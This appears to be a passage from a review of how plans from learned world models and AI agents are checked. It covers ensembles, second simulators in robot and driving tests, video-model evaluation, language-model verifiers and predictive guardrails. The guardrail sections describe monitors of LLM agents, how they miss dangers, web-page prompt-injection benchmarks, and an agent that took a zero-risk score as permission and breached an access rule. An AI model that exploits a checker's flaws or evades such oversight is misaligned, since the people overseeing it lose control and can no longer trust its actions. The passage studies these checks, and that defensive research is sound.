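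Predictions of magically attached cubes became much rarer, but Sommer and Schilling say that retraining reduces but doesn't eliminate model exploitation. A second round of retraining helped only the second model. A warehouse robot would also have to fail before its model could be retrained on those failures. One collision with a glass door might provide the missing data, but only if the camera software can represent the glass.

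In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model on recordings of 200 simulated tasks and devised three internal warning signals. One signal turns a predicted state into an image, encodes the image back into a state, and measures how much the state has changed. On 9,000 recorded sequences not used in training, each signal's correlation with the model's true prediction error was about 0.80 in absolute value.

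They then used this signal to pick the action sequences where the model seemed weakest, ran them in the simulator and retrained the model on the results. With 50 recordings for each of ten new tasks, the average task score rose from 0.276 to 0.325. Recordings of random actions lowered the score to 0.228, and recordings of experts or human players raised it to 0.362.

This is good evidence that easily computed signals can guide data collection, but weaker evidence that they can be used to approve plans, because nobody had optimised the recorded sequences against the model. Tian and colleagues tested scores on optimised plans and found them little better than guessing, although their scores and models were different from the ones here.

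### Ensembles and their disagreement

An ensemble is a set of models, usually copies of one design that start from different random settings and train on the same data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual measure of their disagreement, the average squared distance between each model's prediction and the mean prediction.

Suppose five models predict the warehouse robot's stopping distance on dry concrete as 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 metres. The mean is 2.0 metres and the disagreement is 0.004. For a wet ramp that appears in few recordings, they might predict 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.0 metres. The mean is 2.6 metres and the disagreement is 0.74, so the planner could slow down or ask for help. For the route through the glass door, all five would probably predict a clear path, and the disagreement would be close to zero.

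PETS, a 2018 planner, made its predictions with an ensemble of learned models. MOPO, a 2020 method, also used an ensemble and lowered the score of actions whose predicted outcomes were uncertain. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) calls disagreement within an ensemble the standard warning signal for learned models of this kind, but cites a 2022 study that found disagreement tracked true error inconsistently.

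In her own experiments on a simulated running robot, the correlation between disagreement and error across five models was 0.68 for actions like those of a trained controller but only 0.03 for random actions. Disagreement therefore failed as a warning when the robot behaved unusually. It was more informative in tests of two other model designs, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.42. Vakalis tried to improve the signal by adding a measure of distance from the training data, but the rule that had helped with the first design made the ranking slightly worse for the other two.

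Disagreement may also rank errors correctly while greatly understating their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that in a learned simulator for walking robots, disagreement had a correlation of at least 0.58 with error among predictions equally far into the future. But *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found that the same simulator's squared error after one step was 174 times what the disagreement implied. The simulator's five predictors shared 89% of their parameters. Five separately trained models were twice as well calibrated over 100 steps, though still far too confident. An operator could use disagreement to decide which plans to inspect first, but would need real outcomes to set a safe threshold for vetoing plans.

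*Biased Dreams* (2026) reports that long predicted sequences in one widely used design drift towards states familiar from training, where the ensemble agrees. Low disagreement along such a sequence is therefore weak evidence that the real robot would reach those states. These states also tended to have high rewards, which could make the predictions too optimistic.

Tian and colleagues compared an ensemble with their round-trip check. On Wall, a penalty for disagreement among five models raised success from 0.39 to 0.61, compared with 0.76 for the round-trip check. Models trained on the same wrong positions can all predict the same wrong rate of movement, and adding more of them wouldn't correct the error.

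### Prediction accuracy and planning success

Engineers might choose the checking model with the lowest prediction error. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) tested whether more accurate models make better plans in a two-room navigation task. In the table, an error of 1 means the model predicts the next state no better than assuming that nothing moves. Each success rate comes from 50 trials.

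| Error one step ahead | Success, near goals | Success, distant goals | Success, distant goals with three times as many steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

For near goals, the models that predicted more accurately also produced better plans. For distant goals, the least accurate model did best by a wide margin. Plans made with the other two tended to overshoot and, on average, finished farther from the goal than random actions did. Singh trained each model only once, and the least accurate one also received one past image instead of three, so the experiment can't show that accuracy caused the difference. It does show that one-step prediction error would have been a bad basis for choosing a model.

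The distance measure may explain part of this result. Sommer and Schilling ran the cross-entropy method on a similar two-room task with distant goals. With the same world model, it succeeded in 13% of problems using the distance to the goal picture and 73% using a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining. They also prove that two perfectly accurate models can differ on which of two goals is closer, because scaling up one of the numbers that describe a state changes the distances but leaves every prediction correct.

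*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves with a simple example that even a very small prediction error can reverse a choice. Suppose action A reaches the goal 50% of the time and action B 49%, but the model predicts 51% for B. The planner picks the wrong action because of a two-point error. This lowers its chance of success by only one percentage point, but a search can repeat such mistakes at every step. Conversely, a model can be completely wrong about something that doesn't affect the goal, such as the colour of a warning lamp, and still rank every plan correctly.

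Accurate reward predictions don't guarantee good performance either. Vakalis compared five sizes of one model on the running task. All five predicted rewards well, but those with larger errors about the effects of actions performed worse. The largest model had one of the lowest reward errors but the highest error about the effects of actions, and it performed very poorly.

Like the probability calculations, these results support testing a checking model on plans that the planner chose. A fixed set of these plans may not be enough. Zhang and Li trained two new scoring networks that ranked such sets better than the original score did, but neither raised the planner's success rate. The test also has to include new plans that the planner finds once the checker is in place. This means executing many bad plans, so engineers usually run them in a second simulator instead of the warehouse.

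## Experiments that re-test robot and driving software in a second simulator

Running a plan in a second simulator is useful only if it exposes mistakes that did not appear in the first. The most direct test of this comes from swarm robotics, in which engineers program groups of small robots to work together. In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) tested 1,021 controllers, the programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into movements. They scored each controller in the simulation model used to design it and in other models, then compared the scores with its performance on real robots.

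The controllers came from seven earlier studies and covered 45 tasks, such as carrying items to a nest or gathering on one of two black patches. People wrote some of them. Search programs produced the rest by trying many candidates in one simulation model, the design model, and keeping those that scored best. The search selects a controller much as a planner selects a plan, although a controller reacts to its sensors instead of following fixed steps. Scoring the selected controller again in the design model is therefore an own-model check.

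Ligot and Birattari use the term "pseudo-reality" for a model that differs from the one used to design a controller and serves only to test it. They reason that a controller that still works in a pseudo-reality is more likely to work on real robots too.

### Error, best and regret

They judged each model by three measures. The first, *error*, is the difference between predicted and real performance, divided by real performance and then squared. If a model predicts that a swarm will retrieve 40 items and the swarm retrieves 20, the error is ((40 − 20) / 20)² = 1.

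The second, *best*, is how often a model picks the better of two controllers, measured over 43,520 pairs. The third, *regret*, is the fraction of the better controller's performance lost by a wrong pick, and is zero for a right one. If a model picks a controller that retrieves 15 items over one that retrieves 20, the regret is 5/20, or 0.25.

| | Design model | One different model | Randomly drawn model |
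|---|---|---|---|
| Median error, all controllers | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Median error, evolved neural networks | about 26 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Median error, modular controllers | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Median error, controllers by people | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Better of two picked, all pairs | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Better of two picked, same family | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| Better of two picked, different families | 51% | 67% | 60% |
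| Mean regret, all pairs | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Because the error is squared, a median of 1.0 means the design model's typical prediction was off by 100% of the real performance. The different model was typically off by 51% and the randomly drawn one by 64%. The improvement in picking the better controller was much smaller. The design model did slightly worse than a coin toss and the different model slightly better. Most controllers had only one run on real robots, so luck probably explains some of the wrong picks.

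### Neural networks that fitted the design model

Nearly all the reduction in error came from evolved neural networks, which made up 49% of the controllers. EvoStick, one of the ten methods that produced them, starts each round with 100 networks, keeps the best 20 and replaces the rest with randomly altered copies of those 20. It can adjust 50 connection strengths between the robot's inputs and its two wheels, so the search has many ways to fit quirks of the design model.

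An error of 26 is like predicting about 120 items for a swarm that retrieves 20. The typical error with the different model was like predicting 40. That is still a poor forecast, but an engineer could see from it that the original score was far too high.

The modular methods, which produced 38% of the controllers, mostly combine a few behaviours that people wrote in advance, which leaves the search less freedom. The design model already predicted the results fairly well for these controllers and for those that people wrote. For both groups, a second model made almost no difference to the error.

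The different model picked the better controller in 67% of comparisons between families, where it could give a lower score to a neural network that the design model had scored too highly. When both controllers came from the same family, no model did better than chance.

This advantage between families is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ligot and Birattari had tuned the second model on real results from an earlier, separate experiment. In that experiment, EvoStick beat a modular method in the design model but lost to it on real robots. They adjusted the second model by trial and error until it reproduced this reversal, and then found that it was good at comparing neural networks with other controllers. The new test covered many more methods and tasks than the earlier experiment, so the finding generalises to some extent. But an engineer without such earlier results wouldn't have known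 which model to choose.

### Designing in the second model

The second model might have predicted better simply because it was closer to reality. In that case, engineers should design controllers in it and would not need a separate check. Ligot and Birattari tested this explanation by designing 80 new controllers for two tasks, half in each model, and running each one on 20 real robots.

Designing controllers in the second model did not improve their performance on the real robots. EvoStick's controllers lost 81% of their simulated performance when designed in the original model and 86% when designed in the second. Controllers from Chocolate, a modular method, lost 29% and 25%, respectively.

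The second model's scores were therefore more informative because the search had not used that model to select the controllers, not simply because the model was more accurate. When EvoStick searched in the second model instead, it found controllers that fitted that model too closely. This experimental result agrees with the calculation that a search inflates its own model's scores, and it supports keeping the checking model out of the search.

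### Extra models and larger differences

The models in this experiment were hardly independent. They used the same simulator and physics, and differed only in how much random noise they added to the robots' sensors and wheels. The second model tripled the wheel noise and shifted light readings, which range from 0 to 1, by up to 0.9 in either direction instead of 0.05. An engineer can make such changes in a settings file without building another simulator.

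This suggests that a small change to a model, which takes little work, may be enough to expose a controller that depends on that model's exact behaviour. But a model with noisier wheels would still show the warehouse robot's route through the glass door as clear.

When Ligot and Birattari took the median score from 50 randomly drawn models instead of one, the error fell from 0.41 to about 0.30, and the share of right picks rose from 51% to 53%. The error did not change significantly beyond ten models, and the picks were slightly worse with 500 models than with 50. None of these combinations did better than the single model they had tuned by hand.

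Using models that differed more from the design model added very little. The correlation between the size of the difference and each of the three measures was between −0.02 and 0.03. The error fell slightly as the difference grew, then rose again for the models that differed most. The results probably depended on which settings differed, not on how far apart the models were overall.

In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) argue that an inaccurate simulator can still help engineers estimate a robot's average performance. Before each real trial, their method uses simulations to bet on whether the result will be above or below the current estimate. Results that follow larger bets count for more in the average. They prove that this gives a better estimate than a plain average only if the reduction in random variation outweighs any bias from the unequal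 weights.

They also recommend using a bank of randomised simulators and giving more weight to those that predict well. If the imaginary stakes grow over time, the simulators are providing useful information. Differences between simulators would not be enough to make the stakes grow. But the method needs real trials throughout, so it is better suited to a robot that engineers can safely test many times than to a single plan that might cause harm on its first run.

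### Robots that slid along walls

In another case, noise was the wrong thing to change. Researchers use the Habitat simulator to train virtual robots to find their way through scanned buildings. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) scanned a room with cardboard obstacles and tested nine navigation programs, with 405 runs in the scan and 405 on a real wheeled robot.

Nearly all the programs reached their goals almost every time in Habitat, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. One reason was that robots in Habitat slid along walls they hit, while the real robot stopped when it touched an obstacle. Some programs had learned to use the sliding to cut corners. Habitat measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, so part of the route could appear to pass through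 a wall and be shorter than any possible path.

Kadian and colleagues then tested the same programs with sliding switched off, and the correlation rose to 0.844. On a measure that rewards both reaching the goal and taking a short route, one program scored 0.80 with sliding, 0.44 without it, and 0.58 on the real robot. The corrected simulator underestimated this program's real performance, but it showed that the score with sliding was inflated.

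The researchers tried 11 levels of wheel noise with sliding on and off, and the best setting had no noise, perhaps because their noise model was wrong for that robot. They chose the setting using the same real-world results they used to calculate the correlation, so 0.844 is probably somewhat too high. But switching off sliding has a clear physical justification and should help with other robots that stop on contact.

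A checker built on a second simulator might have allowed the same impossible shortcut. Kadian and colleagues found that several other simulators also let robots slide, a convention from video games, where sliding makes movement smoother for human players.

### Two industrial simulators and one pedestrian detector

Commercial simulators can also disagree about very simple scenes. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested software that warns a driver about pedestrians. They built nearly the same scene in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two simulators from different companies, with a straight road, one car and one pedestrian crossing from the right. They removed buildings and shadows from the PreScan scene to keep the differences small.

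A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, position and direction to find cases in which the two collided or nearly did. It produced 400 such scenarios in each simulator. The detector missed the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios. Borg and colleagues then ran each set in the other simulator.

| Where the search found the misses | Misses found | Missed again in the other simulator | Share |
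|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 | 90% |

Of the 151 PreScan misses that disappeared in the other simulator, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. In the other 45, they still came close but the detector worked. The simulators therefore disagreed partly because they moved the car and the pedestrian differently, and partly because they gave the detector different sensor data. The pedestrians also looked and ran differently in the two simulators.

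The search may have widened the gap because it selected scenarios that looked dangerous in one simulator, and some of them may have depended on that simulator's peculiarities. A planner has the reverse problem, because its search selects plans that look safe.

An engineer who used Pro-SiVIC to check the 229 dangerous PreScan scenarios would have cleared 151 of them. Those 151 would be false acceptances if PreScan was right, or false alarms correctly removed if Pro-SiVIC was right. Borg and colleagues didn't repeat the scenarios with a real car, so we can't tell which from their experiment.

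The two simulators' results did agree at speeds of 72 km/h or more, where the detector missed the pedestrian in every scenario that either search had produced. Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators, and this finding shows how that can help even when results for individual scenarios conflict. Engineers could first repair the failures found in both simulators and investigate the others on a test track.

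### Digital siblings

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, combined test results from two simulators to predict failures in a third. They call the first two, BeamNG and Udacity, "digital siblings". BeamNG lets simulated vehicles bend and deform, while Udacity treats them as rigid bodies. The third was a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a particular vehicle, here a self-driving model car one-sixteenth of full size.

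The researchers tested three neural networks that steer a car within its lane. They trained two versions of each, one on ordinary simulator images and one on images altered to look like photographs, which made six cases. A search program generated 10,260 test roads, which the researchers grouped by the number and sharpness of their bends. For each group, they calculated how often the car left its lane in each simulator, then multiplied the two rates to get a joint failure probability.

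In four of the six cases, this combined prediction had the highest correlation with failures in the digital twin. It also scored highest in four of the six on a second measure, which rewards finding failures without raising false alarms. Averaged over all six cases, the gain was small.

| Average over six cases | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with failure rates in the twin | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
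| Failure-prediction score (1 is perfect) | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Combining results from the two simulators was only slightly better than using BeamNG alone but clearly better than using Udacity alone, so an engineer who doesn't know which simulator is better can use both to avoid relying on the worse one. When Biagiola and colleagues combined measurements of how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane, the correlation was between those of the two simulators in all six cases.

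Multiplying the failure rates counts only failures that occur in both simulators. On one group of roads with three bends, for example, a car failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG, so the product was zero. The car didn't fail in the twin either. This suits Biagiola and colleagues' purpose of choosing failures worth investigating when field tests are expensive.

Multiplying the two simulators' failure probabilities would be a bad rule for a safety veto. If one simulator included a glass door and predicted a certain collision, but the other predicted none, the product would be zero and the robot would set off. A veto should respond to a credible warning from either simulator, for example by using the higher of the two probabilities. If the simulators gave failure rates of 50% and 20%, the veto would use 50% rather than the product, 10%. Using the higher probability would also cause more false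 alarms.

The experiment did not use a full-size car. An earlier study found that steering in the digital twin closely matched steering in the physical model car, which makes the twin a reasonable reference for lane-keeping. That finding is little evidence that the twin is accurate for traffic, rain or pedestrians.

### Video models as test environments

Conventional simulators take a lot of work to build for each new setting, so researchers have begun to test robots inside learned video models. These world models take a camera image and a robot's intended movements and generate the images that should follow. The robot's controller, called a policy, can then react to the generated images as if they came from a camera. A person or another AI model watches the video and decides whether the robot completed its task.

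Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that an early system of this kind ranked policies correctly. The system reproduced a robot arm's movements well but had trouble generating realistic contact with objects.

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a much larger test, reported in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). They adapted the company's Veo video model to a two-armed robot and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks. Veo ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

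They also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and soft toys to the scenes, then recreated these changes in the real world. For one policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across the kinds of change was 0.86. Veo correctly predicted that having to pick up unfamiliar objects would hurt performance most and that soft toys lying nearby would hurt it least.

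The most relevant results for a safety check are the dangerous actions Veo predicted. When asked to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When asked to close a laptop, it did so without removing the scissors lying on it. The researchers reproduced both scenarios with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. These examples show that a video model can reveal hazards before a real trial, but they don't show how many it misses. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, people judged the videos, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper touched something.

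*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports even closer agreement for a video model designed to represent failures as well as successes. Across six policies and 540 trials, the correlation with real success rates was 0.983. Another AI model, GPT-5, judged the videos. The video model received the starting image and each policy's sequence of actions, so the policies didn't have to react to generated images. This is close to checking a finished plan, and easier than a test in which one wrong image can change all the robot's later actions.

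Predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. A model that halved every policy's success rate would still have a correlation of 1. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), two video models overestimated the success rates of three real policies, the opposite of Veo's error.

The errors can also depend on how good the policy is. In *PrimeSim* (2026), one video model underestimated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, while a newer model stayed within 7 points for all eight. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a standard model overestimated weak policies because it generated successful grasps where the real grasps had failed. Both studies used a conventional simulator as the reference. Overestimating weak policies is the more dangerous error for a checking model because it leads to false acceptances.

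### Failed actions that look successful

Many video models learn mainly from recordings of robots doing a job correctly. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails. A video model whose instructions said the attempt failed still generated a clean, realistic video of the robot lifting the carton. *MiraBench* attributes this error to training data in which most attempts succeeded.

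In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how common this error is. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early, and then executed the altered actions to see which failed. One widely used robot model rated about 80% of 484 failing sequences as likely successes. It rated a successful sequence above a failing one only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

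The model was retrained on altered sequences whose outcomes had been checked. In one version, the share of failures that it rated as successes fell to 30%, and it ranked a success above a failure 74% of the time. The share of failures rated as successes averaged 38% over four training runs. In tests on a real robot arm, a similar repair reduced the share of failures that looked like successes from 90% to 33%.

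Retraining also raised the share of successful sequences that the model wrongly rejected, from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, the model accepted only 2.5% of failures but also rejected 99% of successes, both before and after retraining. Counting only false acceptances would have made it look like an excellent checker, even though it rejected nearly everything.

A model can predict a policy's success rate correctly and still be wrong about individual plans. Suppose a policy succeeds in 50 of 100 trials, and the model predicts success only in the 50 trials that failed. The model would then predict the correct success rate while getting the outcome of every trial wrong.

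In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for differences that success rates can miss. They compared seven video models with two conventional simulators and a real humanoid robot, and recorded why and at what stage each attempt failed. In one example, the robot dropped a cloth, while the model showed it reaching for the basket instead. Both attempts failed, but an engineer who trusted the video would try to fix the wrong part of the software. Even the model that best tracked overall success rates was poor at predicting which policies would fail at which stage.

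They also moved, turned or resized objects until a policy that had been succeeding began to fail. In one simulator, the video models underestimated the size of the change in success rate in 95% of comparisons. This is a serious weakness in a checker, because a small change, such as a newly closed door, may make a familiar plan dangerous.

The results of these tests also depend on which policies researchers choose. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may be inaccurate for a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. The policies in Google DeepMind's test were trained on recordings of people operating robots, not optimized for high scores in Veo. The good agreement in that test might therefore not last if a planner kept revising its plan until the plan scored well in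 Veo.

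## Experiments with language models that check plans and answers

An agent built on a language model can book travel, edit files or submit a report by choosing one action after another. Its developers can have a language model check each action before it takes effect. The checker can be the same model in a fresh conversation, which needs no extra setup, or a model from another company. Much of the evidence on which works better comes from tests on questions with known answers, because researchers can then count the errors each checker misses.

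### Verifier gain

A checker's accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the checker approves everything, the checker is right 90% of the time and contributes nothing. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore used a measure they call verifier gain:

*verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right*

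Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so 66% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 6 points. If the checker accepted only 20% of the wrong answers, 87% of the accepted answers would be right, a gain of 27 points.

The measure describes a system that keeps generating answers until the checker accepts one, like a planner that submits a new plan after each rejection. Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per question. It predicted the actual improvement well, and its predictions were better with ten attempts than with three.

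### Checking relatives and strangers

The study covered 37 open models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and nine sets of problems ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science. In the main comparison, 21 of the models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from models in other families. The difference was largest for the newer reasoning models, which gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Replacing an agent's model with a stronger one could therefore make its self-checks less useful.

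Lu and colleagues then measured how similar two models' solutions were, using software that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The checker accepted wrong answers more often when the solutions were more alike. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. This agrees with the theory of N-version programming, in which pairing two programs helps most when different cases are hard for each. Similar solutions are only indirect evidence that the same cases are hard for both models, but other researchers have measured shared errors directly.

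Some reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. This may also explain the small gains from self-checking, since a model that has already corrected the errors it can find will find few more on a second check. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of the Qwen3 family's solutions but only 1–2% of those from two older families.

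Family names are a rough guide to whether two models are independent. All four "DeepSeek" models in the study began as Qwen models, which DeepSeek then retrained on the output of its own larger model. The study counts them as a separate family, so some of the cross-family pairs had a common ancestor. This probably makes the measured advantage of checking across families smaller than it would be for unrelated models.

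Checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where testing an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, you can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Checking helped less with questions of fact, because a checker that lacks the relevant information can't verify the answer.

Developers can also train a model to check itself better. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some copies of three small models to solve mathematics problems and other copies only to judge their own solutions. They then had all the copies judge solutions by another model. The smallest model's accuracy as a judge rose from 46% to 62% after training in judging, but stayed at 46% after training in solving. The two kinds of training helped the largest model, with 7 billion parameters,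 about equally, raising its accuracy from 64% to 70% and 69%. Poor checking is therefore partly due to how a model is trained, at least in mathematics, where a program can label every practice solution as right or wrong.

### Wrong answers about medical images

Questions about images are closer to a robot's problem, because the checker has to interpret a scene. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models questions about X-rays, microscope slides and other medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

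General leniency does not fully explain why checkers accept so many errors, because they are more likely to accept their own. The researchers collected 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one without being told which model had written it. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was in general and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when it was the checker's own.

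Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a checker accepted half of other models' errors, its odds of accepting them would be 1. If its odds of accepting its own errors were 2.3 times as high, it would accept 70% of them, and if they were 8.5 times as high, it would accept 89%. A checker from another model would catch more of those errors but would still accept half of them.

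Part of this effect is a general preference for familiar answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the checkers also favoured their own right answers. The preference was on average 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers than for right ones, but this gap varied widely between models, and three of the six showed little difference. The study therefore shows that checkers find their own errors harder to catch, but not how much of this comes from shared blind spots and how much from a familiar style of answer.

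Hiding a model's earlier answer when it checks a question removes that answer's influence, but the model can still repeat its error because it has the same training and the same image. Jin and colleagues had the models solve the questions again without seeing their earlier answers. When the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. By a stricter count, only 125 of 1,503 wrong answers became right.

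Marking the relevant region of the image, or cropping the image to it, didn't clearly help either. When the researchers tried this on one set of scans, the models accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, and didn't reliably get better at telling them apart.

A precise fact was more useful in another test, where the question was whether an object lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. The checkers gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when the researchers supplied the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when they supplied the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant.

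### A small test instead of a second opinion

In response to these results, Jin and colleagues designed MirageCheck, a repair that uses the same model throughout but changes the question. It rechecks only answers the model has already accepted. Suppose the model was asked which kidney has a cyst and answered "the left".

1. In a new conversation, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. Suppose it now answers "the right".
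2. Without seeing the image, the model turns the conflict into a neutral question, such as "On which side of the spine is the cyst?"
3. In another new conversation, it sees only the image and the neutral question, and writes down what it observes.
4. It then receives this observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The first answer stands only if the model picks it.

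The second answer thus helps define a test but doesn't count as a vote. The observation also comes from a conversation in which the model had not already given an answer that could bias it. When the researchers showed the model both answers during the observation step, false acceptances rose by 3 percentage points.

MirageCheck reduced the average false acceptance rate from just over 70% to between 40% and 45%, depending on the table in the paper, but it also made the checker reject more right answers. On one dataset, the false acceptance rate fell from 72% to 40%, while the share of right answers rejected rose from 15% to 31%. Rejecting the same number of answers at random would have reduced the false acceptance rate only to 66%, so the test did more than make the checker stricter.

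The repair, MirageCheck, took about nine model calls per answer. To test whether the extra calls alone explained the improvement, the researchers compared it with a majority vote among nine ordinary self-checks. On the questions where both methods gave a verdict, MirageCheck accepted 56% of wrong answers and the vote accepted 76%, because repeated self-checks mostly make the same errors.

The researchers also gave each model the verdicts as feedback and let it revise its answer over five rounds. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-checks but ended at 41.3% with MirageCheck, so MirageCheck prevented the decline without improving the answers.

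A similar test might help the warehouse robot. If the doorway is clear in one prediction and closed by a glass door in another, software could check for a handle at waist height in the middle of the doorway. The robot's existing camera software may well be able to recognise a handle. But the software can only make this check if one of the predictions includes a glass door.

### Predictive guardrails

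An agent's action can look harmless but cause trouble later. Researchers have therefore built predictive guardrails, programs that use a world model to predict the consequences of an agent's action and intervene before the agent takes it.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent setting up a programming project on a computer. The agent upgrades the computer's main copy of Python so that the project will run, but this breaks other programs that need the old version, and the owner may have to reinstall the whole system.

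SafePred uses a language model as its world model. It first turns safety documents into a list of rules. Before each action, the language model receives the rules, the task, the current screen, the agent's recent steps and its plan. It describes how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, then names any rules the action would break. A simple formula converts the broken rules into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, SafePred blocks the action and returns the explanation to the agent, which revises both the action and its overall plan.

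In tests with GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule from 22% to 34% on one benchmark. On another, made up of attacks that use text on a web page to try to give the agent new instructions, the share rose from 51% to 96%. The predictor was always a different model from the agent, so these results can't show whether using a different model helped.

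*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller world model. A language model converts each step into numbers, and a small network trained on recordings of agents combines them into a running summary of fixed size. When the agent proposes an action, the network predicts the next summary and calculates two scores from it, one for immediate danger and one for accumulated risk. DreamGuard then allows the action, puts it on hold or blocks it. For example, an agent might find a confidential file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link. Each step looks routine, but the score for accumulated risk should rise over the sequence.

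DreamGuard's training method makes it more independent of the agent than another language model would be. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with several seconds or more for SafePred. On new recordings from the benchmark used for training, DreamGuard flagged 96% of the dangerous sequences and 4% of the safe ones. On an attack benchmark it hadn't trained on, it flagged 77% of the dangerous sequences but also 29% of the safe ones.

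Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred on their four benchmarks, where it flagged only 15% to 38% of the dangerous sequences. This looks very different from its developers' results, but Lin and colleagues counted warnings on recorded sequences, whereas the developers let the agent respond to the feedback and judged what it did in the end. A guardrail can miss many dangers and still improve an agent's behaviour by repeating the rules to it and making it reconsider its plan.

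### The same predictor or a different one

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly compared same-model and different-model prediction. In their main test, agents carried out office tasks under rules about which tools, files and information they could use. A safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the agent breaks these rules. A second score measures how much of the task the agent completed.

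This comparison always used Qwen3.5-27B as the agent. The agent worked without a predictor, with a predictor it could choose to consult, or with a predictor that could veto its actions.

| Predictor | Safety, no predictor | Safety, advice only | Safety, veto | Task completion, no predictor | Task completion, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (same model) | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
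| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 78.8 | 72.9 | 81.5 | 84.1 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.4 | 72.6 | 81.1 | 84.8 | 82.3 |

With a veto, the safety score rose by 8.3 points when Qwen predicted the consequences of its own actions, compared with 2.7 points when Gemini predicted them and 3.7 when DeepSeek did. So using a different model to make the predictions brought no advantage here.

Each row has its own baseline, which is the same agent's score without a predictor. The three baselines differ by up to 2 points, which shows how much the scores vary by chance. This variation is too small to reverse the ranking. Qwen's own predictions would have raised safety by 6.3 points even against the highest baseline, while Gemini's would have raised it by only 4.7 points against the lowest.

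Gemini may have been a less effective predictor. When Zhao and colleagues had Gemini act and predict for itself, the veto also raised the safety score by 2.7 points, the same gain as when Gemini predicted for Qwen. The comparison changes both the predictor's quality and whether it matches the agent, so with only two alternative predictors it can't separate their effects.

Optional advice lowered the safety score in all three rows. When Qwen could consult itself, it did so in 47% of the tasks and changed its next action after 95% of the predictions, but only 12.5% of the results counted as corrections of something unsafe. In other cases, agents treated a prediction of zero risk as permission to go ahead. One agent was about to submit a compliance report, received a risk score of zero and submitted the report without further checks. The benchmark then recorded a breach of an access rule.

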